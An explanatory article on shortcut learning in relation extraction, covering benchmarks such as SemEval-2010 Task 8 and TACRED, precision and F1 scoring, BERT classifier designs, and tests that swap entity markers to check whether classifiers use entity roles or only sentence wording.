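# Shortcut learning in relation extraction: whether the wording of a sentence can stand in for the roles of its entities

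## What relation extraction is and how a neural classifier does it

Relation extraction is the task of identifying which things a text relates to one another, and how. The output is a set of triples of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Victor Hugo, born in, Besançon). Many such triples together make a knowledge graph, a database whose nodes are entities and whose labelled edges are relations. Wikidata and DBpedia are public examples, and search engines and recommendation systems use such graphs. The main practical reason for automating the task is that maintaining these graphs by hand takes a great deal of labour (Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers*). Research on relation extraction began more than thirty years ago with hand-written rules, then moved to statistical learning and later to neural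 networks.

In open relation extraction, a system names each relation using words from the text, while in closed relation extraction it chooses from a list fixed beforehand. The experiments on shortcuts concern the closed version, and mostly one step of it, relation classification, in which the system is given a sentence with two marked entities and chooses the relation that the sentence states between them, or "no relation".

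### One sentence, from text to database

*Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) uses an example sentence in which Mike Penner is survived by a brother, John, "a copy editor at the Times", and a former wife, "Times sportswriter Lisa Dillman". A system that works in stages first finds the mentions, here three people, a newspaper and two job titles. It then works out what they refer to (John is John Penner, the Times is the Los Angeles Times) and gives each a type such as person, organisation or title.

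Next the system marks a pair, such as Mike Penner as the first entity and Lisa Dillman as the second, and passes the sentence to the relation classifier. The right label is "per:spouse", because the guidelines for this data count a former spouse as a spouse. The system stores the triple (Mike Penner, per:spouse, Lisa Dillman), then runs the same sentence through the classifier again with another pair marked. For John Penner and the Los Angeles Times, the right label is "per:employee_of". For John Penner and "sportswriter", it is "no relation", even though the sentence describes somebody as a sportswriter.

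The order of the pair matters too. Marriage holds in both directions, but employment does not. Swapping the triple's two arguments (the entities that the relation connects) would incorrectly list the newspaper as an employee of its copy editor.

A sentence with n entities has n(n − 1) ordered pairs to classify, which is 2 for two entities, 6 for three, and 30 for the six in the Penner sentence. Zhang and colleagues list six triples for that sentence. Adding the reverse of the marriage and sibling relations brings the total to 8, which leaves 22 pairs with no listed relation. Longer sentences tend to have an even larger share of pairs without a relation, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of entities, while writers seldom relate everything they mention to everything else.

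Some systems ignore the order of the entities in a pair, which halves the number of candidate pairs. In *A Labeled Graph Kernel for Relationship Extraction* (2013), for example, a sentence naming three proteins yields three candidates instead of six. *Exploiting Entity BIO Tag Embeddings and Multi-task Learning for Relation Extraction* (2019) describes both options and calls the ordered one "considerably harder", because the classifier must also work out which entity is the head of the relation and which is the tail.

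The imbalance can be extreme over a whole corpus. *Relation Extraction with Contextualized Relation Embedding (CRE)* (2020) describes a dataset of New York Times sentences in which only about 5,000 of 233,000 entity pairs, roughly 2%, are labeled with a relation. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the labels come from the knowledge base Freebase, and a fact missing from Freebase counts as no relation.

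### The benchmark datasets

SemEval-2010 Task 8 began as a competition in which ten teams ran their systems on the same sentences. Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues (2010) assembled the 10,717 sentences, released 8,000 for training and kept 2,717 for testing. Each sentence has two marked nouns, which are common nouns rather than names, and is labeled with one of nine relations or Other.

| Relation | Example | Sentences |
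|---|---|---|
| Cause-Effect | cancers caused by radiation | 1,331 |
| Component-Whole | an apartment with a large kitchen | 1,253 |
| Entity-Destination | a boy going to bed | 1,137 |
| Entity-Origin | letters from foreign countries | 974 |
| Product-Producer | a factory that makes suits | 948 |
| Member-Collection | trees in a forest | 923 |
| Message-Topic | a lecture about semantics | 895 |
| Content-Container | a bottle full of honey | 732 |
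| Instrument-Agency | a phone operator | 660 |
| Other | none of the nine | 1,864 |

Every relation except Other has two directions. Cause-Effect(e1,e2) means that the first marked noun is the cause, and Cause-Effect(e2,e1) means that the second one is. In "cancers caused by radiation", the marked nouns are "cancers" and "radiation", so the right label is Cause-Effect(e2,e1). A classifier chooses among 19 labels, 18 directed ones and Other.

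The organisers searched the web with between one hundred and several hundred patterns for each relation and gathered about 1,200 candidate sentences per relation. Two annotators labelled each candidate independently, and the organisers dropped any without a consensus. The distinctions between relations can be fine. For example, apples that "were already put in the basket" when the speaker arrived are Content-Container, while apples that somebody then quickly puts there are Entity-Destination. Before settling their disagreements, the annotators gave identical labels to 96% of the Content-Container candidates but only 58% of the Entity-Origin ones. Hendrickx and colleagues concede that the pattern search made the sentences somewhat uniform, since many of the Content-Container queries centred on a few stock words such as "box" and "suitcase".

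TACRED, built by Zhang and colleagues, is about ten times as large as SemEval and closer to the needs of a knowledge base. Its 106,264 examples come from a yearly evaluation of knowledge-base systems. The years 2009 to 2012 are used for training (68,124 examples), 2013 for development (22,631) and 2014 for testing (15,509). The sentences average 36 tokens, against 19 in SemEval. The 41 relations of people and organisations vary widely in size, with 3,862 examples stating a person's title and 33 stating the date on which an organisation dissolved. Of all the examples, 79.5% are labelled "no relation".

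Each TACRED example marks one entity as the subject and the other as the object, and its label gives the relation from subject to object. The converse relation, which holds when the two entities are swapped, often has its own label. For example, "per:children" is the converse of "per:parents". Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk assigned most of the labels. They saw each sentence with both entities highlighted and chose either a relation that fit the entities' types or "no relation".

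The accuracy of those labels is disputed. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 examples and estimated that 93.3% were labelled correctly. Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, ran 49 relation classifiers over the development and test data and selected the roughly 5,000 examples that at least half of the classifiers got wrong. Trained linguists checked these examples and changed about half of the labels. That rate does not apply to the whole dataset, because the selection favoured errors. In a control group of easy examples, the linguists changed only 8 to 9% of the labels. Correcting the test set still raised the 49 classifiers' average F1 score (explained below) from 62.1 to 70.1.

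Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, relabelled the whole dataset, again with crowd workers but with stricter quality control. Their labels differ from the originals in 23.9% of sentences, partly because they also redefined some relations. They removed non-English sentences and sentences with badly drawn entity boundaries, which left 91,467 sentences, of which 63.2% have no relation. Scores on the three versions of TACRED are therefore not comparable.

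Another benchmark, FewRel, tests whether a system can learn a new relation from a handful of examples. It has 100 relations with 700 Wikipedia sentences each. According to *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* (2021), people checked these sentences after they were labelled automatically. FewRel and TACRED are still in use, for instance in *Few-shot Continual Relation Extraction via Open Information Extraction* (2025).

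### Precision, recall and F1

Counting right answers is a poor way to score data of this sort. On the TACRED test set a program that always answered "no relation" would be right on 12,184 of 15,509 examples, or 79%, and would extract nothing. Researchers therefore use two other measures, precision and recall, which became standard in information extraction with the Fourth Message Understanding Conference, an evaluation of 1992. Precision is the share of a classifier's answers with a given relation that are correct. Recall is the share of the true cases of that relation that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean,

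F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays low if either of the two is low.

Suppose a test set contains 50 true cases of "founded by" and 10 of "cause of death", among many examples without a relation. A classifier gives the following answers:

| Relation | True cases | Answers given | Correct answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| founded by | 50 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
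| cause of death | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the relations' F1 scores, here 0.47, so the rare relation counts as much as the common one. Micro-F1 pools the counts for all relations before computing F1. Here the classifier gave 45 answers, 32 of them correct, and there were 60 true cases, so micro-F1 is 0.61. The official SemEval score is macro-F1 over the nine relations, and an answer with the right relation but the wrong direction counts as an error. Papers usually report micro-F1 for TACRED. Neither score includes a separate F1 for "no relation" (TACRED) or Other (SemEval), but a classifier loses precision when it reports a relation where there is none.

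Higher precision often comes with lower recall. *Relation Extraction* (2017), a survey, notes that classifiers trained on mostly negative examples tend to predict "no relation" too often, which raises precision and lowers recall. The imbalance is larger for hand-written patterns. On TACRED, Zhang and colleagues measured 86.9% precision and 23.2% recall for their patterns (an F1 of 36.6), while their neural network reached about 65% on both. These measures only compare a classifier's answers with the labels, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut can still score high.

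### From a marked sentence to a label

Most of the classifiers in the early experiments on shortcuts build on BERT, a network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*. BERT is an encoder, which turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. A tokeniser first cuts the sentence into words and word fragments from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special token in front of them that corresponds to no word. This token is called the whole-sentence token here, because its final vector serves as a summary for classification. Every token starts out as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position and the text segment it belongs to.

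A stack of 12 layers (24 in the larger model) then transforms these vectors. The central operation in each layer is attention. From every token i the layer computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The output for token i is a weighted average of the value vectors of all tokens, in which token j has the weight

softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the key vectors. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. The scores 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After the last layer each token has a vector of 768 numbers (1,024 in the larger model) into which information from the whole sentence has flowed.

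BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, it mainly learns to predict a random 15% of word pieces, most of them blanked out, from the words on both sides. For a particular task, one then adds an output layer with one row of weights per label and trains the whole network further on labelled examples. This training adjusts the weights to lower −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. BERT is old by the standards of the field, but the scheme is still current. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents it as a way to classify text in a single pass.

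The input to a relation classifier must also identify the two entities in question, because the Penner sentence alone doesn't show which of its 30 pairs is meant. *Matching the Blanks* (Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2019) marks the pair with entity markers, four new tokens that open and close the first and the second entity. When the label was predicted from the whole-sentence token, adding markers raised F1 on the development data from 23.4 to 65.7 for TACRED and from 71.6 to 81.2 for SemEval. The gain on SemEval may be smaller because its sentences are shorter and each comes with only one labelled pair.

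With the markers in place, there remains a choice of which vectors to hand to the output layer. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Models Learn the Directionality of Relations?*, set three designs side by side, and their abbreviations are useful. Write h₀ for the final vector of the whole-sentence token, h₁ and h₂ for the final vectors of the markers that open the first and the second entity, and W for the weights of the output layer. Leaving out small intermediate layers, the simplest design, EM-C, computes

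p = softmax(W h₀).

Everything about the marked pair has to reach the label by way of h₀, so attention must carry it there from the markers. EM-ES uses the same input but discards h₀ and joins the two marker vectors end to end:

p = softmax(W [h₁ ; h₂]).

The first half of the joined vector always belongs to the first entity and the second half to the second, and the output layer has separate weights for each half.

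Wu and He (2019), in *Enriching Pre-trained Language Model with Entity Information for Relation Classification*, combined both kinds of information in a design they named R-BERT. They put dollar signs around the first entity and hash signs around the second. For each entity R-BERT averages the final vectors of its word pieces and passes the result through a small layer whose weights are the same for both entities. The whole-sentence vector goes through a similar layer of its own. The three results, e₀ for the sentence and e₁ and e₂ for the entities, then go to the output layer together:

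p = softmax(W [e₀ ; e₁ ; e₂]).

R-BERT reached a macro-F1 of 89.25 on the SemEval test set, the best published result at the time. When Wu and He removed parts of the model, it scored 87.99 without the entity vectors (a version very close to EM-C), 87.98 without the dollar and hash signs, and 81.09 without either. Baldini Soares and colleagues had reported 89.2 for EM-ES, using the larger BERT.

In all three designs, Cause-Effect(e1,e2) and Cause-Effect(e2,e1) are two different rows of W. The output layer does not represent that they are one relation with its arguments exchanged, so a classifier has to learn anything it computes about direction from the training examples.

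## Surface cues, roles and shortcuts: what separates them

A relation classifier receives a sentence, two marked entities and their order, but its training does not require it to use all three. A useful way to describe a classifier is by which parts of the input can change its answer. A classifier that does not use the markers gives the same answer for every pair of entities in a sentence, even if it otherwise handles the sentence well.

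Write s for the sentence with its words in order, and e1 and e2 for the first and second marked entity. The experiments on shortcuts turn on six rules:

| Rule | What the answer may depend on |
|---|---|
| Word-set rule | the words of s, without their order |
| Event heuristic | s |
| Type heuristic | type(e1) and type(e2) |
| Event+type heuristic | s, type(e1) and type(e2) |
| Name rule | the names of e1 and e2 |
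| Role rule | s, and the places of e1 and e2 in it |

The definitions of the three heuristics come from Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*. They treat classification as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each relation r. The event heuristic answers yes if s mentions r, and the type heuristic answers yes if the types of the two entities fit r. The event+type heuristic requires both:

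E(s, r) = 1 and T(type(e1), type(e2), r) = 1.

In "Steve Jobs was born in California in 1955", a model can correctly assign the relation "date of birth" to Jobs and 1955 by checking only that the sentence mentions a birth and that the two entities are a person and a year. Neither check depends on the roles of the entities in the sentence, so a second person named there would also pass when paired with 1955.

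The word-set rule and the event heuristic use only surface semantics, meaning what the wording conveys regardless of which two entities are marked. Structural understanding means giving answers that change correctly when the marked entities or their roles change. Of the six, only the role rule has the information needed for this.

### Following the grammar while ignoring the markers

A heuristic can ignore roles and still use word order. The word-set rule can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The event heuristic can, and it may use any amount of grammar, but like the word-set rule, it is unaffected by the markers.

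*Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural Networks* (dos Santos, Xiang and Zhou, 2015) quotes two SemEval sentences in which e1 is the first marked noun and e2 is the second. In "The war resulted in other collateral imperial conquests as well", e1 is "war", e2 is "conquests", and the label is Cause-Effect(e1,e2). In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", e1 is "burst", e2 is "pressure", and the label is Cause-Effect(e2,e1). A classifier can therefore get both labels right from the verb phrase alone, by answering (e1,e2) for "resulted in" and (e2,e1) for "has been caused by".

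That is real knowledge of English. Now exchange the markers in the second sentence, so that "pressure" is e1 and "burst" is e2. The pressure still caused the burst, and the correct label becomes Cause-Effect(e1,e2), but a classifier that goes by the verb phrase still answers (e2,e1). Exchanges of this sort did great damage to BERT classifiers in 2021, when Lyu and colleagues saw macro-F1 scores of 81 to 89 on SemEval fall to between 8 and 62. They also plotted the attention of one such classifier on a sentence about a train crash "caused by" an attack, and most of it went to the word "caused". (They concede that researchers dispute how well attention explains a network's output.)

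### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish shortcuts from other decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut also works on those new examples, and so scores high on a standard benchmark, but unlike the intended solution, it fails on data that differ systematically from the training data.

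Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would all separate the two classes, and an ordinary test set can't show which of them the network uses. When they moved the objects to other corners, performance fell to chance, so the network had learned location. They note that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". In relation classification, the intended rule is less open to dispute because the label specifies the roles of e1 and e2.

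A formal version appears in work on choosing optimisation algorithms by machine learning. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core feature c and a spurious feature u. With y for the correct answer, u is spurious if

P(y | c, u) ≠ P(y | c) in training, and
P(y | c, u) = P(y | c) in deployment.

During training, u carries information about the answer that c lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning means the predictor relies on u.

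Taken literally, this definition excludes the clearest cases in relation extraction. If the core feature is the role of each marked entity, it already determines the label, so no other feature can add information, even in training. The verb phrase would then not count as spurious, although a classifier may well rely on it. The definition works better where the core feature predicts the correct label imperfectly, or where labeling errors correlate with the wording.

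Another approach looks at inputs on which two cues conflict. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that act on a spoken or written instruction and a camera image. In that setting, a shortcut is a policy that relies on an irrelevant visual cue instead of the instruction, so the robot's behaviour hardly changes when the instruction does. If training paired instruction A with cue A and instruction B with cue B, the test pairs instruction A with cue B and instruction B with cue A. In relation extraction, the entity markers correspond to the instruction because they determine which question the classifier has to answer. Swapping the markers in a passive sentence creates the same kind of conflict.

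Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, turn conflicts of this kind into a measure for problems with two classes. Suppose a classifier only has to decide whether e1 is the cause or the effect. Let feature α be the voice of the sentence, active or passive, and feature β the role of e1. Take all pairs of inputs that differ in α and agree in β. S(α) is the share of these pairs on which the classifier gives the same answer twice, minus the share on which the correct labels are the same. S(β) is the same difference for pairs that agree in α and differ in β. Voice is a shortcut relative to role if S(α) < S(β), and the size of the bias is

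(S(β) − S(α)) / 2.

A classifier that uses only voice predicts the same label for two passive sentences even when their correct labels differ, so S(β) = 1 − 0 = 1. It predicts different labels for an active and a passive sentence even when e1 has the same role in both, so S(α) = 0 − 1 = −1. The bias is therefore 1, the maximum. For a classifier that always identifies the roles correctly, S(β) and S(α) are both 0. The simplest inputs for measuring S(β) are pairs in which the same sentence appears twice with the markers exchanged.

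The definition is broad. Li and colleagues prove that, if a core feature exists, every classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to it. Knowing that a classifier has a shortcut is therefore not very informative unless we also know which feature it is and how large the bias is.

### Correlations, artefacts and legitimate evidence

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a correlation in a dataset between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut arises when a classifier bases its decisions on such a correlation.

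A cue can correlate with a label without affecting a trained classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" occurs as when it does not. To find out whether a classifier uses a cue, they had a language model remove the cue while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the classifier gave the suspected label a lower probability. Of ten cues that correlated with a label, nine affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same examples.

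Correlations also differ in origin. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds, the running example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, do spend more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data. These include annotation artefacts, which are regularities introduced by the habits of collectors or annotators. For example, the SemEval organisers' search patterns brought in boxes and suitcases, although containers in general are more varied.

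Some predictive words are legitimate evidence for a relation. The word "caused" makes Cause-Effect far more likely, as it should. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates two senses of "spurious" that researchers tend to conflate. In the first, any single feature that predicts the label is spurious, because a word's meaning depends on its context. In the second, only a correlation without a direct causal explanation is spurious, so "caused" is spurious only in the first sense.

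Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a better way to sort such cues, using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that had neither. In film reviews, the title "Titanic" scores low on both, so a sentiment classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, and a classifier that ignored it would make mistakes. Relying on a necessary feature is a fault only when the classifier neglects other necessary features.

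The same applies to relation extraction. Changing "caused" to "followed" in the sentence about the burst removes the Cause-Effect relation, so the verb is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because the marked entities may be two other nouns, or the same two in the opposite order. Entity types are also evidence, at least for ruling relations out, since a year can't be anyone's parent. The fault in the event+type heuristic is that it omits the entities' roles.

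Names are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. If another writer's name replaces Hugo's in "Victor Hugo was born in Besançon", the sentence still states a birthplace, so the name is irrelevant by the test of Joshi and colleagues. But the name matters to someone filling a database with true facts, because Hugo was born in Besançon and the other writer may not have been. Relevance depends on the task, and the task in relation classification is to identify the relation a sentence states, whether or not the statement is true.

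### Exchange the arguments, and the relation must become its converse

The role rule has a property that one can check without looking inside the classifier. Let f(s, a, b) be the answer when a is the first marked entity and b the second. Then

f(s, b, a) = conv(f(s, a, b)),

where conv turns a label into its converse. It turns Cause-Effect(e1,e2) into Cause-Effect(e2,e1), "parent of" into "child of", and "no relation" into itself. Lyu and colleagues state the requirement for sentences such as "Jack is the father of Jackson": a model that recognises both the meaning of the sentence and the order of the entities should predict the inverse relation when the markers change places.

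The requirement rests on the fact that sentences such as "Dante loves Bice" and "Bice is loved by Dante" are true in exactly the same circumstances. Philosophers disagree about whether the two sentences describe one fact or two. Dixon's *How to Be a Postmodal Directionalist* takes up that dispute, but the weaker point that both are true together is enough for a classifier.

In practice conv depends on the list of labels. All nine SemEval relations are asymmetric, meaning that they never hold in both directions between the same two things, and each name lists the roles in order, cause before effect and component before whole. When Hendrickx and colleagues planned the task in 2009, they noticed that if an earthquake causes aftershocks, the pair (aftershocks, earthquake) is not an instance of Cause-Effect and could correctly be labeled Other. They therefore asked for the "most informative" order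 and relation. The final labels avoid this problem by including (e1,e2) and (e2,e1) versions of each relation. If a list has a label for a person's religion but none for a religion's followers, the converse of that label has to be "no relation".

A classifier can meet the requirement and still be wrong. One that always answers "no relation" meets it perfectly, and so does one that reverses the direction of every relation. A useful test must also check the answers against the correct labels.

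### Where the wording is enough

Answers based on s alone can be correct throughout a test set only if no sentence appears in the set twice with different labels. The relation determines whether such answers can still be correct when the entity markers are swapped or when the question is about another pair of entities.

Marriage is a symmetric relation, which by the usual definition (given, for instance, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) is one that holds from y to x whenever it holds from x to y. Exchanging the markers should therefore not change the answer "spouse", so the event heuristic passes this test of direction. The choice of pair still matters. One sentence used by Rosenman and colleagues states that Loomis is married to Hilary Mills, who wrote a biography of Norman Mailer. All three are people and the sentence mentions a marriage, but of the three possible pairs, only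 Loomis and Mills are married to each other.

With a person and a birthplace, the entity types determine the direction of the relation, because people are born in places and not the reverse. If the marked pair is (Besançon, Victor Hugo), the types alone show that the birthplace comes first. The event+type heuristic therefore gets both orders right without using the grammar, as long as the sentence contains only one person and one place.

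Entity types don't help when both roles take the same type of entity, as with parent and child or a company and the company it buys. In planning their task, Hendrickx and colleagues used the example "Yahoo has made a definitive agreement to acquire Flickr". The wording makes it clear that Yahoo is the buyer, but whether e1 is the buyer depends on which company is marked as e1. A classifier can do without the markers only if e1 is always the company named first, or always the buyer, and then it is relying on a convention of the dataset.

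Sentences that state several relations cause the most trouble. Another example from Rosenman and colleagues gives Edward's place and year of birth (York, 1561) and names his parents, the married couple John and Mary. The event heuristic cannot choose among the four relations in this sentence (birthplace, date of birth, parenthood and marriage). Adding entity types narrows the choice for a person and a year, but the heuristic then gives John and Mary the same date of birth as their son. The three people form six ordered pairs, two labelled "parents", two "children" and two "spouse". All six pairs have the same types, so a rule that uses only the sentence and the types must give them all the same label, and at most two will be right. Rosenman and colleagues collected thousands of questions like this and found that classifiers trained on TACRED often accepted the wrong pair.

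### How far words alone go on SemEval

The organisers of SemEval-2010 Task 8 supplied a baseline that relied on words alone. It was a Naive Bayes classifier, which scores each relation r by multiplying how common r is by how often each observed word occurs with r:

P(r) × P(w1 | r) × P(w2 | r) × …

The method has no representation of grammar. Hendrickx and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 57.5 for it, against 82.2 for the best system in the competition and about 6 for random guessing. Two of the ten teams did worse than this baseline. Its scores on individual relations ranged from 75.1 on Member-Collection, where a few collective nouns are often enough to identify the relation, to 28.0 on Instrument-Agency, where the best system reached 68.5.

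So using nearby words gave about 70% of the best score. This result doesn't quite measure the word-set rule, because the organisers describe the input as a local context of two words, and which words are local depends on which nouns carry the markers.

Dos Santos and colleagues provide a cleaner figure. They trained a network that processes a sentence in windows of three words. Given the whole sentence and each word's distance from the two marked nouns, the network reached an F1 of 84.1. Without the distances, nothing in the input showed which nouns were marked, but the network still reached 74.3, almost nine-tenths of the full score, with wrong directions counted as errors. This test nearly isolates the event heuristic. The network was then given only the stretch from the word before the first marked noun to the word after the second, a cut that itself shows which pair is meant, and it scored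 82.8, still without distances.

Baldini Soares and colleagues found that BERT did about as well without entity markers as with them on SemEval, but far worse without them on TACRED. Conflicting labels can account for only part of that gap, since Rosenman and colleagues found more than one label in just 3.46% of TACRED's sentences. Sentence length may matter more, because a long sentence can state several facts, and without markers the input doesn't indicate which of them the label refers to.

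These scores measure how well a classifier could do by using a shortcut. They do not show that a classifier given the markers ignores them. To find out whether a classifier uses the shortcut, one has to change its input and see whether its answer changes.

### Four changes and what each can expose

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrows two kinds of test from software engineering. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the answer the same, while a directional expectation test makes a change that should alter the answer in a known way. Both can be used on unlabelled sentences.

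Any such change can also introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share most of their words, but in which the first sentence does not imply the second. It classified 93.6% of the pairs from MNLI correctly and 56.2% of those from HANS, a challenge set (a test set built so that a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers). The HANS sentences also contain constructions rare in MNLI, which may account for part of the drop. Exchanging the markers adds no new words, but it can put the second marker before the first, an order that may not appear in a classifier's training data.

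The table shows four changes to an invented sentence, "Yahoo, a rival of Google, acquired Flickr", with Yahoo as e1 and Flickr as e2. The entries hold if each rule answers correctly before the change and e1 always came before e2 in the training sentences. "Wrong" means that the change exposes the rule by making it answer incorrectly. The role rule is right in every row.

| Change | Correct answer | Word-set rule | Event or event+type heuristic | Type heuristic | Name rule |
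|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the markers: Flickr is e1, Yahoo is e2 | converse | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Exchange the names in the text: "Flickr … acquired Yahoo", with Flickr now e1 | unchanged | right | right | right | wrong |
| Mark another pair: Google is e1, Flickr is e2 | no relation | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Rephrase: "Flickr was acquired by Yahoo …", with Yahoo still e1 | unchanged | wrong if "by" affects its answer | wrong | right | right |

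Several entries in the table depend on the three companies having the same type. With a person and a birthplace, the event+type heuristic would pass the test that swaps the markers, so that test is most informative when both entities could fill either role. Swapping the names is a much harder test if the markers move with them. In "Flickr, a rival of Google, acquired Yahoo", with Yahoo still e1, the correct answer is the converse of the original, but every rule in the table still gives the original answer.

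## Exchanging the first and second entity: the direction test

Exchanging the markers takes the least work of these four changes, because it needs no new sentences or annotation. Lyu and colleagues used it in 2021 to build a test called Relation Direction Recognition. They copied the test sentences of SemEval-2010 Task 8 and exchanged the markers of the two nouns in each copy, leaving every word in its place. They then reversed the labels, so that Cause-Effect(e1,e2) became Cause-Effect(e2,e1), but left Other unchanged. The original sentences make up set A and the copies set B, and a sentence and its copy are called paired samples. They train a classifier once, on the ordinary training data, and then test it on both sets.

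### Three scores

Performance Difference (PD) compares the overall scores on the two sets:

PD = |P_A − P_B|.

Here P is macro-F1, though any other overall score would work. PD is a coarse measure, since a classifier that always predicts Other gets a perfect 0.

Predictive Immobility Rate (PIR) looks at individual sentences. Take the set on which the classifier scores higher (set A, for every classifier trained in the ordinary way) and keep only the sentences it answers correctly there. PIR is the share of these on which it gives the same answer in the other set:

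PIR = (correct in the better set, and same answer in both) / (correct in the better set).

Since the correct label reverses when the entities are exchanged, an unchanged answer must be wrong in one of the two sets. A classifier whose answer depends only on the sentence has a PIR of 1.

Paired Predictive Rate (PPR) is the share of all N sentences that the classifier answers correctly both times:

PPR = (correct in A and correct in B) / N.

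PIR and PPR leave out the sentences labelled Other, because their label is the same in both sets and can't reveal anything about direction.

The five toy sentences below are shown with the answers of an imaginary classifier. In set A, the first italicized noun is e1 and the second is e2.

| Sentence | Correct in A | Answer in A | Correct in B | Answer in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *burst* was caused by *pressure* | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) |
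| The *war* resulted in *conquests* | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) |
| My *apartment* has a large *kitchen* | Component-Whole(e2,e1) | Component-Whole(e2,e1) | Component-Whole(e1,e2) | Other |
| *Letters* came from foreign *countries* | Entity-Origin(e1,e2) | Entity-Origin(e1,e2) | Entity-Origin(e2,e1) | Entity-Origin(e1,e2) |
| A *bottle* full of *honey* fell over | Content-Container(e2,e1) | Component-Whole(e2,e1) | Content-Container(e1,e2) | Content-Container(e1,e2) |

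With accuracy in place of macro-F1, P_A is 4/5 and P_B is 2/5, so PD is 0.4. The classifier gets four sentences right in A and gives two of them (the burst and the letters) the same answer in B, so PIR is 2/4 = 0.5. It gets only the war sentence right in both A and B, so PPR is 1/5 = 0.2.

PIR doesn't count cases like the apartment sentence, where the classifier changed its answer when the markers changed but the new answer is also wrong. The bottle sentence raises P_B but not PPR, because the classifier answered correctly in B but misread the sentence in A.

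### What the classifiers did

Lyu and colleagues tested EM-C (which uses only the whole-sentence vector), EM-ES (only the marker vectors), R-BERT (both sentence and entity vectors) and C-GCN, an older network that passes information along the links of a grammatical parse. All figures are percentages. The last column, estimated from the others, gives the share of answers right in A that changed in B but were still wrong.

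| Classifier | A | B | PD | PIR | PPR | Changed, still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-C base | 81.27 | 7.66 | 73.61 | 79.03 | 3.27 | about 17 |
| EM-C large | 89.00 | 15.96 | 73.04 | 65.77 | 12.95 | about 20 |
| EM-ES base | 86.46 | 40.38 | 46.08 | 18.17 | 33.94 | about 43 |
| EM-ES large | 89.23 | 61.39 | 27.84 | 5.75 | 57.36 | about 30 |
| R-BERT base | 86.81 | 46.38 | 40.43 | 8.66 | 42.33 | about 43 |
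| R-BERT large | 89.13 | 62.11 | 27.02 | 5.70 | 59.21 | about 28 |
| C-GCN | 84.79 | 25.15 | 59.64 | 3.20 | 24.17 | about 68 |

(The estimate is 100 − PIR − 100 × PPR/A. It treats macro-F1 on set A as if it were the share of sentences answered correctly, which should put it off by no more than a few points.)

The three large BERT classifiers score within a quarter of a point of one another on the ordinary test set, but their PPR ranges from 13 to 59. The official SemEval score does not show this difference, even though it counts a wrong direction as an error.

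Lyu and colleagues conclude that EM-C base predicts relations mainly from the meaning of the sentence, without using the order of the entities. The results fit this conclusion, since the model repeated nearly four-fifths of its correct answers when the entity markers were swapped.

The description fits the other designs much less well. R-BERT large repeated only 5.70% of its correct answers. About two-thirds of them changed to the correct converse, and more than a quarter changed to some other wrong label. C-GCN repeated just 3.20%, fewer than any of the BERT classifiers, but got only 24.17% of the pairs right. A network that relied on the wording alone would have a PIR of 100, so C-GCN must respond to the exchange, but usually incorrectly.

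Lyu and colleagues don't break these errors down by label. A breakdown would be useful because the errors have different consequences. Repeating the same answer after the exchange adds a false triple to a database, with cause and effect reversed, while switching from Cause-Effect to Other only leaves out a true triple.

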